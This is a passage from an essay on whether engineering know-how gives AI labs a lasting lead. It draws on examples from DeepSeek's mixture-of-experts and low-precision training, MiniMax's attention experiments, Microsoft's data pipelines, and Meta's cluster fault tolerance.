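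The software now has two aims, and if α is too large, it sends tokens to worse experts to keep the load even, which makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on a different mechanism, a bias term for each expert. The router adds the bias to an expert's score when it chooses experts but ignores it when it weights their outputs. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose two experts compete for a token with scores of 0.620 and 0.615, and their biases are −0.004 and +0.003. The adjusted scores are 0.616 and 0.618, so the second expert gets the token, but its output is still weighted according to its original score of 0.615.

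To test this, DeepSeek trained two versions of a 229-billion-parameter model on 578 billion tokens each, one with biases and one with auxiliary losses. The version with biases scored higher on a programming test (46.3% against 40.2%) and a mathematics test (39.6% against 37.2%), but slightly lower on a test of general knowledge (67.2% against 68.3%).

A smaller experiment shows that an outsider could easily draw the wrong lesson from this. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the usual auxiliary loss, which enforces balance within each passage of text, gave a prediction error of 2.258, and the biases gave 2.253. But an auxiliary loss that enforced balance only across the whole batch also gave 2.253. The gain therefore seems to come from letting a mathematical text rely heavily on a few experts, as long as other texts in the batch use the rest. Dropping the auxiliary loss was one way to allow that,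 though DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty within each passage (α = 0.0001) to prevent extreme imbalance.

The bias method fits in a paragraph, so it counts as a recipe, but knowing it does not make large mixture-of-experts models easy to train. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker Nvidia described its largest model, which has 550 billion parameters. Each expert layer has 512 experts, and 22 of them handle each token. Nvidia's engineers tracked the load on the busiest expert as a multiple of the average, which can be at most about 23. It stayed at about 1.2 in the typical layer, but in the first expert layer it started at 4.8 and had reached about 12 after 12 trillion tokens of training.

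At around 16 trillion tokens the loss, which should fall or hold steady, began to climb. The engineers compared the model's internals with those of a smaller sibling and found the lopsided experts and abnormal growth in some of the signals that pass between layers. They still do not know whether either was the cause, but they fixed the run by going back to a copy of the model saved at 15 trillion tokens and cutting the whole run to 20 trillion. They also began immediately to shrink each adjustment to the model, which normally happens near the end of training.

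DeepSeek had similar trouble with V4, whose loss spikes and two fixes came up earlier. *DeepSeek-V4* shows how much work it can take to make a fix practical. The engineers first went back to an earlier copy of the model after each spike, but the spikes returned. Choosing experts with slightly out-of-date parameters stopped them but made each step take about 20% longer. So the engineers wrote software that detects a spike, goes back a short way, switches the fix on, and later switches it off, which makes the average slowdown negligible. The second fix limits certain internal values to the range from −10 to 10.

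V3's training, by contrast, needed no rollbacks. V4 was harder to train even though DeepSeek's staff had more experience by then. Know-how from training a model of one size evidently carries over only in part to a model more than twice as large.

### Getting the tokens there

When a token uses an expert on another chip, its list of 7,168 numbers must be sent there and a result sent back. DeepSeek sends the list at one byte per number and the result at two, so each use takes 3 × 7,168 = 21,504 bytes. With eight experts in each of 58 layers, this comes to about 10 megabytes per token if each use needs a separate transfer. The correction pass adds more traffic.

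DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in groups of eight, called nodes. Chips in the same node exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second, and chips in different nodes at only 50. The engineers found that communication took about as long as calculation, so a program that did one and then the other would have left the chips' calculating parts idle about half the time.

They approached the problem in two ways. First, they wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe. Like other methods for large models, it splits the layers into stages and assigns each stage to different chips, as on an assembly line. DualPipe feeds data in from both ends of the line at once. Each chip then handles predictions for one set of tokens and corrections for another, and can calculate for one while it communicates for the other.

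They also changed the model to suit the wiring. V3's router may send a token to experts on at most four nodes. The software sends one copy of the token to each of these nodes over the slow connection, and the fast connection distributes it inside the node. The fast connection is 3.2 times as fast, so it can serve an average of 3.2 experts per node in the time the slow one takes. Across four nodes, that is about 13 experts, more than the eight that V3 uses. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the general approach as aligning each design decision with the constraints of the hardware. To make the scheme fast enough, DeepSeek's staff wrote their own low-level communication code and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to run it.

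This know-how is hard to copy because it is specific to a particular machine. A rival with a different ratio of connection speeds would have to work out its own node limit and rewrite the code. The know-how also goes out of date quickly for the same reason. For V4, DeepSeek dropped the four-node limit and redesigned how it divides the work.

DeepSeek's new method divides the experts into small waves, so that chips calculate for one wave while the tokens for the next are in transit. Its engineers calculated that communication adds no time as long as a chip performs no more than 6,144 operations for each byte it can transfer. When they ran finished models, the method was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. They then published the code for Nvidia chips, so any team with those chips can use the method without the months of work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such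 know-how protects a lead for long.

### Calculating with eight bits

The second example is low-precision arithmetic. A computer stores a non-whole number as a sign, an exponent that selects a power of two, and a fraction that selects a point between that power and the next. The fraction has 23 bits in the standard 32-bit format and 7 in BF16, the 16-bit format common in AI training. The 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3 has 4 bits for the exponent and 3 for the fraction, which allows eight steps between one power of two and the next. Just above 1, it can store 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on, so 1.06 rounds to 1. Between 8 and 16, it can store only whole numbers.

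Eight-bit numbers take half the memory and half the bandwidth of 16-bit ones, and chips can in theory multiply them twice as fast. That is a large saving for a model that takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, as long as the model still learns.

One danger is the format's narrow range. Its largest number is 448, and its smallest above zero is about 0.002. To fit their data in, engineers multiply a whole table of numbers by a scaling factor that brings the largest entry to 448, and divide by the factor afterwards. A single large outlier can make the factor too small to preserve small entries. If the largest entry is 100, the factor is 4.48, and an entry of 0.0002 becomes 0.0009, which rounds to zero.

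DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own factor, so that an outlier harms only the numbers in its own group. If the largest number in a group of 128 is 0.01, the factor is 44,800. The entry of 0.0002 becomes 8.96, rounds to 9, and comes back as 0.000201, an error of less than half a per cent.

The shape of the groups mattered a great deal. DeepSeek used square blocks of 128 by 128 for the model's parameters, and strips of 128 for the numbers that the model computes about each token, with each strip belonging to a single token. Square blocks everywhere would have been simpler, because the software has to regroup the strips when the correction pass reads the same tables in the other direction. The engineers tried square blocks for the quantities that carry corrections back through the layers, in a run of around 300 billion tokens on a model with 16 billion parameters. Training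 diverged, meaning that the loss rose and did not recover. They suspect that corrections vary enormously from token to token, so that any block covering many tokens contains outliers. A team without this knowledge would have to choose the strips by luck or go through a similar failed run.

Rounding errors also build up when the software adds thousands of products together, as it does constantly. DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it multiplies 8-bit numbers. A total near 10,000 can then be stored only as a whole number, so adding 0.4 a hundred times, one addition at a time, leaves it at 10,000 instead of 10,040. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

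The engineers solved the problem by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, the shortest interval that did not add too much time. They note that some existing 8-bit training software still used the chip's imprecise sums by default, so a team that relied on the default settings would have had the problem without knowing.

Some quantities have to stay in 16 or 32 bits throughout. DeepSeek kept the router, the attention calculations, the steps that rescale numbers between layers, and the model's first and last components at higher precision. It also stored a 32-bit master copy of every parameter so that small updates weren't lost to rounding. If a parameter equals 1.0 and each training step raises it by 0.0002, every increase rounds away in the 8-bit format and the parameter never changes. In the master copy the increases add up. After about 300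 steps the total passes 1.0625, halfway to the next number the 8-bit format can represent, and the 8-bit version moves to 1.125.

With all this in place, the loss of the 8-bit models stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit models in comparisons at about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

### From eight bits to four

Nvidia has since extended the same ideas to four bits, in a format called NVFP4. With two bits for the exponent and one for the fraction, it can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so it depends almost entirely on the scaling. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the original paper, lists more than 80 contributors in separate groups for numerical methods, software and infrastructure. Only one person appears in all three groups. Hardly anyone on the project can have known all of the work at first hand, which makes it an example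 of what Schulman calls "organizational knowledge".

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in this format and believes it is the largest model that anyone has trained stably and accurately in four bits. The engineers added two safeguards for the corrections. One mixes the numbers together before rounding, so that an outlier is spread over its neighbours. The other rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 1.2 becomes 1.5 with a probability of 40% and 1 with a probability of 60%, which averages to 1.2. The engineers also kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers, and several other parts, at higher precision. To measure the effect of using four bits, they copied the model at three points in the run and continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss differed from that of the four-bit run by less than 0.4%.

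The engineers still ran into a rounding problem, in a part of the program unrelated to the 4-bit format. At about 8 trillion tokens, the loss suddenly rose. To save bandwidth, someone had switched each chip's running sums of corrections to the model's output layer from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. The output layer learns mainly from predicting the next token, but also from two auxiliary predictions of later tokens, each with a twentieth of the weight. The 16-bit format has seven fraction bits, so adding anything below about 0.004 to a total of 1 has no effect. The small corrections from the auxiliary predictions were lost, one of those predictions began to go wrong, and the rest of the model followed. The run recovered after the engineers returned to an earlier copy of the model and restored the 32-bit sums.

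DeepSeek reduced traffic between chips in nearly the same way in V4 but avoided Nvidia's problem. Its chips send each other the corrections for the experts in 16 bits, which halves the traffic, but each chip then adds up what it has received in 32 bits. The two procedures would sound almost identical in a summary. Both teams have now published theirs, so the next team can learn about the problem from one sentence, whereas Nvidia discovered it by losing part of a run.

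DeepSeek's engineers also built tools for finding such faults. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and chips working in parallel do not always finish in the same order. A failed run may therefore behave differently when it is repeated. For V4, the engineers wrote versions of the main calculations that always add in the same order, so they can replay a loss spike exactly and look for its cause.

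By October 2026 there were enough competing 4-bit methods for a comparative study, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026). In November *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reported that a much smaller model, with about four billion parameters, trained about 20% faster in four bits than in 16. Its developers used Nvidia's published method, software and training data. They did not exempt the final layers from four bits, as Nvidia had, but they did switch to 16 bits for roughly the last quarter of the run. A 20% gain is a compute multiplier of 1.2, the size that Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds, and here outsiders got it by following published instructions.

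### An idea that passed the small tests

Some know-how is knowing what will fail at full size. The Chinese company MiniMax learned such a lesson publicly. In ordinary attention, a language model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and a text of 10,000 needs about 50 million. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

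MiniMax built two generations of models that mixed linear and ordinary attention. For the next model, M2, which has 230 billion parameters according to LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), it went back to ordinary attention alone. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small mixed models had matched ordinary ones on the standard tests of the time. At a larger scale, the mixed model was clearly worse at questions that require several linked steps of reasoning, a weakness those tests had not measured.

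Sun's team then built a test for this weakness and improved the mixed design until it seemed to match. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance at an even larger size, or whether the design had other weaknesses. The team had also run into serious rounding problems when it applied reinforcement learning to the previous model, and Sun writes that linear attention is far more sensitive to precision than ordinary attention. He concludes that "discovering the real problems is often far harder than solving them".

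Another attempt failed for a different reason. The team took a partly trained model with ordinary attention and continued training it with a kind that needs less compute, in which many comparisons cover only nearby tokens. Performance dropped as texts grew longer. The team found that the parts of the model that look up information from far back in the text had formed early in pretraining, and later training could hardly change them. MiniMax accidentally left code from this experiment in the files it released with M2. Outsiders could not tell from the code that the idea had failed, and asked why the final model did not use it.

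The published explanation also misled people. In *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), tscholak, a blogger whose team builds models with mixed attention, recalls that within days the internet had concluded that efficient attention was dead. MiniMax had not said this, and Sun had called the remaining problems solvable. In June 2026 Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combined ordinary attention with a component called Mamba, which also works from a running summary. It was about as accurate as other leading open models and ran faster. MiniMax had returned to the subject on 26 May 2026, when one of its managers posted a diagram of a new attention design that skips most comparisons. According to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the diagram showed the model writing 15.6 times as fast on texts of a million tokens.

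The same broad idea worked for one team and failed for another, depending on the details and the date. This partly supports Schulman and Liang, since the idea was public and MiniMax's staff were competent and had already built two models around it, yet they still could not make it good enough in 2025. Because results depend on the details and the date, a rival's warning is also less useful than it seems. Sun points out that training data keeps changing, so an experiment on last month's mixture might give the opposite result today.

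### What DeepSeek published and what it left out

Most of the know-how described here comes from public papers. DeepSeek published the formula for the bias terms and the size of their adjustments, the four-node limit, the shape of the blocks, the interval of 128 and the list of components that need higher precision. A sceptic may say that know-how that can be written down in a report is only a long recipe, and will spread as R1's recipe did.

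There is good evidence that engineering know-how spreads between labs. According to SemiAnalysis, MiniMax's M2 models use 256 experts per layer, sigmoid scores and an extra prediction of later tokens, all of which were in DeepSeek's V3. In the V3 report, DeepSeek also asked chip makers to support separate scaling factors for small groups of numbers, and noted that Nvidia had already announced similar support for its next chips. DeepSeek needed custom code for this in 2024. Less than two years later, Dory's developers got a more extreme version from Nvidia's standard software. Chip makers and developers of software libraries benefit from turning one lab's know-how into a feature for all their customers, so it can spread without anyone changing jobs or stealing anything.

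But a report leaves a lot out. The best-known figure in the V3 report, a training cost of $5.576 million, covers only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments. A small part of the missing cost can be estimated from three large-scale comparisons in the report, on bias terms, 8-bit arithmetic and the extra prediction. If each took two runs, the six runs processed about 4 trillion tokens on models with about 21 billion active parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 15% of the compute of V3's pretraining. These are only the experiments that worked well enough to publish. A rival that trusts the results can skip this expense, but if it wants to change anything because its chips or data are different, it has to repeat some of the experiments.

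Reports also tend to omit the reasons for design choices. DeepSeek's engineers chose which components to keep at higher precision "after careful investigations", which they do not describe. In V4's first three expert layers, a fixed rule based on the token's identity replaces the learned router, and the paper does not explain why. Nvidia's worst imbalance was in its first expert layer, and DeepSeek may have seen something similar, but neither team reports an experiment that would settle this. A competitor can therefore copy the rule without knowing when it will stop working.

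DeepSeek's engineers also wrote V3's training software from scratch. A lab that had only a description of that software would still have much work to do before it had a program that could run for two months on 2,048 chips without a serious failure. Keeping that many chips working and preparing the training data also take a great deal of know-how.

Published research may also give outsiders a distorted picture of what works. Schulman remarked that people tend to forget published methods that are finicky or very hard to implement. The methods people remember from the open literature are then the easy ones, and the finicky ones that work well at scale mainly benefit labs patient enough to get them working. Schulman did not draw this conclusion himself, and it would be hard to test from outside, but it would explain why so much work remains after reading the papers.

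The cases suggest roughly how long such protection lasts. Latent attention took months to develop. Standard software replaced DeepSeek's 8-bit methods in less than two years, and the mistake that interrupted Nvidia's run became public in the same year. None of these techniques alone would have held off a capable rival for long. This weakens Liang's claim less than it may seem to, because he never said that any technique was the moat. A team that has just solved one problem is well placed to solve the next, and it can stay a year ahead even as everything it did the year before becomes widely available.

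Two facts about his own company weaken his argument, however. He described the staff behind V2, V3's predecessor, as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, none of whom had returned from abroad. If such a group could join the leading labs within a few years, mainly by using published work and its own experiments, then know-how takes less time to build than the word "moat" implies. A team can also lose its members, and the contributor list in the V3 report marks ten researchers and engineers as having already left.

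## Data pipelines and reliable computing clusters as know-how

DeepSeek's papers explain its routing and rounding methods in detail, but they contain little about how its staff prepared the training text or what they did when chips broke. Outsiders see little of this work, and neither job can be explained in a page, so if engineering know-how protects a lead anywhere, it should do so in data preparation and cluster repair.

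*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), from Microsoft's AI division, gives an unusually full account of both data pipelines and computing clusters. The division built its first in-house reasoning model from a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 Nvidia chips. Its staff processed all the text themselves and used no ready-made datasets.

### From raw crawl to training mix

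Most of the raw material is web pages, whose HTML mixes the main text with menus and footers. Microsoft's engineers found that many standard extraction tools drop formulas and program code but keep the sentences around them. They wrote separate extractors for some valuable sites. For others they used a language model that could keep or delete passages but not add any. They trained on Wikipedia's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the extracted text but gave better results.

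Next, software removes duplicates. Repetition does more harm as models grow, because a large model can memorise a repeated page instead of learning anything general from it. Exact copies are easy to find, because identical pages produce the same short code. Near-copies are harder to find, because a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare.

The usual solution is MinHash, which breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words, gives every run a pseudo-random number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the proportion of all their distinct runs that appear in both. Repeating this with 100 different numberings gives each page a signature of 100 numbers, and two pages that agree on 85 of them share about 85% of their runs. The software then compares only pages whose signatures partly agree, which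 it can find by sorting. Microsoft's threshold for a duplicate was 80%.

This still misses many near-duplicates. Some sites generate thousands of calculator pages that differ only in their numbers, so the engineers reduced each page to its most frequent words and compared those. Many students write nearly the same program for the same exercise, so another model grouped documents by meaning and the engineers kept a few from each group. When a document appeared in two datasets, they kept it only in the one they ranked higher. As a result, changing one dataset can remove text from another, and someone who doesn't know the ranking may draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment on either.

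Labs filter text for quality with simple rules, small classifiers trained on labelled examples, and language models as judges. *CuraWeb* (2026) compares a pipeline that filters by rules alone with one that also uses a model. Models trained on the two sets of text performed about equally well, but the second pipeline kept twice as much high-quality text, which matters to a lab that is running out of it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting an already cleaned pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion. It also compares the old and new data recipes by training a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each. The new recipe did better on every group of tests.

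Finally, engineers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Microsoft's pretraining mix was as follows.

| Source | Distinct tokens available (trillions) | Tokens used (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
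| Other web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Microsoft trained the model on the mathematics data more than five times and left out most of the multilingual text. A rival can copy these proportions quickly, but they suit Microsoft's datasets and goals. The engineers were trying to improve a score in which coding had half the weight.

Labs also differ over synthetic data (text that language models write or rewrite). Microsoft used none in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. Edvin T. Berhane argues in the essay *Model Maker Moats* that a growing share of pretraining data is synthetic, and that synthetic text and filtering will both improve as language models do, even if the best models are closed. If so, synthetic data makes this know-how harder to protect, because a follower can pay to use the leader's model for part of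 the work.

### Why every step needs trial runs

Engineers can't tell by reading a batch of documents whether it will improve a model, so they train small models to find out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method in which each trial model gets half its text from the previous large run's mixture and half from the new source. Microsoft AI also raises a new source to 50% of the mix to measure its effect, then tests it in the full mixture on a series of larger models.

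The proportions are harder to settle, because the value of each source depends on what else is in the mix. When Microsoft's engineers trained several thousand small models on different mixtures, text they added to improve coding sometimes seemed to improve general knowledge too. They distrusted public tests because copies of the questions had spread across the web and into the training data, so they scored the models on nearly 40 private sets of text, including the company's own code and problems it had commissioned from outside experts.

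Results from small models can mislead engineers about data, as they misled MiniMax about attention. For an earlier generation, the engineers prepared one mixture that was about half code and another with much more science. Small models trained on the science mixture did better on science, as expected. The engineers then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through and finished ahead, even on science. The engineers suspected two sources that made up 11.8% of the science mixture and only 0.3% of the other. These contained good science text with many near-duplicates, which may have helped a small model but soon left a larger one with nothing new to learn.

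By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, each of these two runs took about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly as much as the whole pretraining of DeepSeek's V3. Anyone can now read the lesson for free, but it is only that small trials can give the wrong answer, so a lab still has to check its own mixtures at several sizes.

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models together with their data and code, ran into another problem with small trials. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), small models do no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so a better data mixture may not change their scores. The institute's researchers therefore measured the probability a small model gives to the correct answer, which improves gradually. To decide which tests belong together, they collected 23,000 scores from 70 outside models. They would have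 learned little from the trials without this work, although it produced no training text.

### An open project's results

The institute has also published its mixture experiments in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method developed for Olmo 3. They train many small models on random mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and use it to find the best mixture. Earlier teams had disagreed about nearly every detail of such methods. One, for example, recommended trial models of only a million parameters. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of mixtures by models of that size correlated at only 0.73 with the ranking by billion-parameter models, while models of 15 million parameters or more reached at least 0.89.

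They also found that the number of trials has to grow in proportion to the number of categories of text. Their rule is three times the number of categories, plus three, so 64 categories need 195 trial models. The categories keep changing as staff add, split and clean datasets, and starting again each time takes a lot of compute, so they kept the old proportions among the categories that had not changed and recalculated only the rest.

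Reusing old proportions was tested over five rounds of changes, which ended with 64 categories. A billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of the resulting mixture did 11.6% better on the test tasks than one trained on the categories in proportion to their size. Recalculating all the proportions after each round gave only slightly better results and took almost four times as many trial models. The best mixture that reused old proportions matched the final performance of the size-proportional mixture in about a third of the training steps.

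That is a compute multiplier of about 3, but only compared with a lab that does not weight its data at all, and frontier labs probably all do. The experiments also stopped at a billion parameters, while the reversal in Microsoft's mixtures appeared at 23 billion. Competitors can therefore learn from the study a good procedure for finding a mixture, but not which mixture a frontier lab should use.

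### What a rival can take

One person can memorise a training method, but a corpus is too large to memorise and would have to be copied. At about four characters per token, Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens would fill 120 terabytes. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 11 days, and a security team should notice the transfer. Berhane likewise argues that no single person can leak trillions of tokens.

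The corpus is easier to copy than its size suggests, though. The programs that extract, filter and mix the text would fit on a memory stick, and a rival that had them could rebuild much of the corpus from the public web. It would still lack the licensed books and the records of what the lab had tried and rejected. Microsoft AI published the proportions but withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons.

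A released model also exposes some of what its makers put into it, because rivals can distil it. Berhane writes that "the product is also a piece of the factory" and doubts that terms of service prevent distillation. Distillation recovers what the model learned about the subjects the rival asks about, but not the documents, the private tests or the reasons for each choice, so it helps a follower catch up with the model on sale more than build the next one. Berhane therefore thinks that algorithms and data are weak barriers, but that a lab's processes for evaluating and combining them are a strong one, because nobody can distil or buy those processes.

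### Why large clusters keep stopping

In pretraining, chips normally work in step. Each one computes corrections from its share of the text, and all of them combine their results before the next round begins. If one chip crashes, the others stall waiting for its results. A slow chip, known as a straggler, delays all the others. Engineers at Meta, which develops the Llama models, find stragglers by measuring how long each chip spends exchanging data with the others. The straggler is usually the chip with the shortest times, because it starts the exchange last and hardly has to wait.

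To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. After a crash, the engineers or their software replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work. Frequent checkpoints take time, and infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. If saving takes *c* minutes, the interval between checkpoints is *t* and failures come every *M* minutes on average, then

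$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{c}{t}+\frac{t}{2M}$$

The first term is the time spent saving checkpoints. The second is the work repeated after a failure, which comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when *t* = √(2*cM*), where it equals √(2*c*/*M*).

If each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a job on 16,000 chips fails about every 3 hours. If saving a checkpoint takes two minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 27 minutes, and the job loses roughly 15% of its time to saving checkpoints and redoing lost work. On 100,000 chips, a failure comes every half hour, the best interval is 11 minutes, and the loss is about 37%. These estimates leave out the restart itself. If each restart takes ten minutes, the larger job loses another third of its time, and most of the money spent on its chips is wasted.

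The easiest remedy is to shorten the pause. Microsoft's software copies the model's state from the chips to the host machines' ordinary memory, and a separate process writes it to storage while training continues. Shortening the pause from two minutes to five seconds cuts the losses in the example from 15% to 3% and from 37% to about 7%. The engineers also kept spare machines ready and restarted the software without rebuilding the whole job. Over the main run, Microsoft AI lost 51 hours and finished with 90% of the ideal speed. Repeated work took only 6.5 of those hours. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from periods when the job kept running but slowed down.

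### What the published records show

The 50,000 hours in the example are realistic. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 16,384 chips, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats the company's figures for 54 days of that run. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in that period, about one every three hours, or one per 51,000 chip-hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Automated recovery still kept the job training more than 90% of the time.

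Two years later, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) described a Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At eight chips to a server, that is one interruption about every two and a half hours, or roughly every 80,000 chip-hours, so Meta's machines had become considerably more reliable. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

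The causes had changed as well. Faulty computing units fell from first to fourth place because Meta had learned to isolate bad chips quickly, and memory failures became the top cause. Failures of devices attached to the servers rose from a negligible share to 18% of the total, partly because of a bug in the software inside some storage drives. Engineers with experience of one set of machines can therefore only partly predict what will go wrong with the next.

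ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, counted 38,236 obvious failures and 5,948 hidden ones in three months on its training clusters, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). One job on 9,600 chips still spent up to 97% of its time on useful work over three months. ByteDance's engineers change the data and code during long runs and expect that some of their own mistakes will inevitably cause failures, so the recovery system can return to an earlier version of the code. The system also removes a group of suspect machines quickly instead of searching for the exact fault while thousands of chips stand idle.

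Clusters need skilled operators at any scale, and small labs can lose a much larger share of their time to failures than Meta did in pretraining. The final reinforcement learning runs for the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model lasted about five days, and at least one of those days was lost to instability. The job was a tiny fraction of the size of Meta's, and a later run of the same kind used only 224 chips. The comparison isn't exact, because reinforcement learning has its own ways of failing.

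Meta's engineers concluded that the usual approach no longer works at 100,000 chips. They expected a failure every 18 minutes, whereas the 32,000-chip job's failure rate would predict one about every 50 minutes, so reliability per chip had apparently worsened. A restart took up to 10 minutes even after much optimisation, partly because the time needed to connect the chips to one another grew from 17 seconds at 16,000 chips to about 200 seconds at 98,000. If each restart takes the full 10 minutes, only 44% of the time is useful.

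They divided the chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. Once repaired, the group copies the latest parameters from a healthy one while the others train. At the end of that round, it sends corrections of zero and receives the other groups' corrections, which bring it up to date. With this design, the whole system stops for about 3 minutes per failure instead of 10. Out of every 18 minutes, it runs at full capacity for 8 and at eleven-twelfths for 7, so it averages about 80% of full capacity.

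The engineers calculated that percentage rather than measuring it, because they had the 98,000 chips for only one short test, in which they disabled a group on purpose. The test exposed two unexpected causes of delay, each of which added 45 seconds. One was software that protects the power supply from sudden changes in demand. They had to use just 256 chips to check that dropping groups does not harm the model. Even a company that owns the machines gets little practice at this scale, and a rival can't get that practice by reading about it.

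*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) gives 30 interruptions per 1,000 machines per week in pretraining. Its total of more than 3,000 a week for a cluster of 100,000 chips seems to count each chip as a machine. With eight chips per machine, the total would be about 375 a week, or one every 27 minutes, which is closer to Meta's estimate.

### Faults that raise no alarm

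A chip can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Because the chips share their results in every round, one bad number can spread to the whole model.

On Meta's 32,000-chip job, 37 interruptions came from corrupted or invalid numbers. The engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but each search took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues found the faulty server by working out which one held those parameters.

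These searches are slow because a jump in the loss may come from a chip, a programming error, a poor setting or a bad batch of text. One remedy is to make training exactly repeatable, as DeepSeek's engineers did for V4's main calculations. Microsoft's engineers gave up a network feature that speeds up communication so that two runs with the same software and machines would produce bit-for-bit identical models. If a repeated step gives a different result, something is wrong with the machines or the software. The Beam team also used repeatable training to study jumps in the loss. Once it had excluded other causes, it could find the bad text and write filters to catch it, which improved its data.

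### What went wrong with GPT-4.5

Three people who built GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in 2025, later discussed the project in a recorded conversation. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the project lasted about two years and took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Planning began about a year before training and included large test runs to check that each improvement still worked at larger scale. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to spread training across several.

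*Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the speakers' account of going from 10,000 chips to 100,000. Ten times as many parts cause ten times as many failures, even though each part fails no more often, and faults too rare to matter in a small cluster become routine. OpenAI saw kinds of failure that the manufacturers had never observed. The failure rate was highest early in the run and fell as the engineers came to understand the new hardware.

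One fault was in software. The team was chasing several problems that seemed unrelated, including a crash that happened only once in a hundred or a thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. It was torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the free software many labs use to build their models. With certain data, the function ran rarely used code that read the wrong part of the computer's memory. When an engineer corrected the faulty line, all the outstanding problems disappeared.

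The PyTorch bug supports both sides of the argument about know-how. Its cause can be explained in one sentence, and because PyTorch is public, a single fix can spare every other lab the same search. But finding the cause the first time took monitoring tools and the discipline to keep investigating a crash that the engineers could have tolerated. OpenAI's staff thought that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, the previous model, which suggests that work that is hard the first time becomes much easier for those who have already done it.

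### What a newcomer can buy

Much of a data pipeline is already available for free. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on four public text sources, relying entirely on filters that others had applied. This saved a great deal of work, but the team did not remove pages that appear in more than one source, so the mix contains near-duplicates. These may do little harm at this size, but Microsoft's experience suggests that they would do more in a larger model.

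Olmo 3, a more careful open effort from late 2025, nearly matched Qwen2.5 in mathematics but not in coding. Its 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9 on the institute's group of mathematics tests and 39.7 on coding. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model of the same size from 2024 whose makers had not released its training data, scored 64.7 and 48.3. The difference cannot be attributed entirely to data, since the two models differ in other ways.

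Post-training data follows a similar pattern. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes how the institute's staff evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models over four to five months in 2024 to develop Tülu 3, a post-training recipe. The newsletter estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the published recipe, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. A follower can therefore reach the leader's earlier position with far fewer resources, provided that the leader documents what it did.

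A lab can rent a cluster's chips, storage and spare machines from a cloud company and use free software to save checkpoints and restart jobs. The largest jobs required changes to these products. Microsoft's engineers began with PyTorch's checkpointing library and rewrote most of it, which made saving more than ten times as fast. Meta's engineers had to replace part of Nvidia's standard communication software because it could not drop a failed group and continue.

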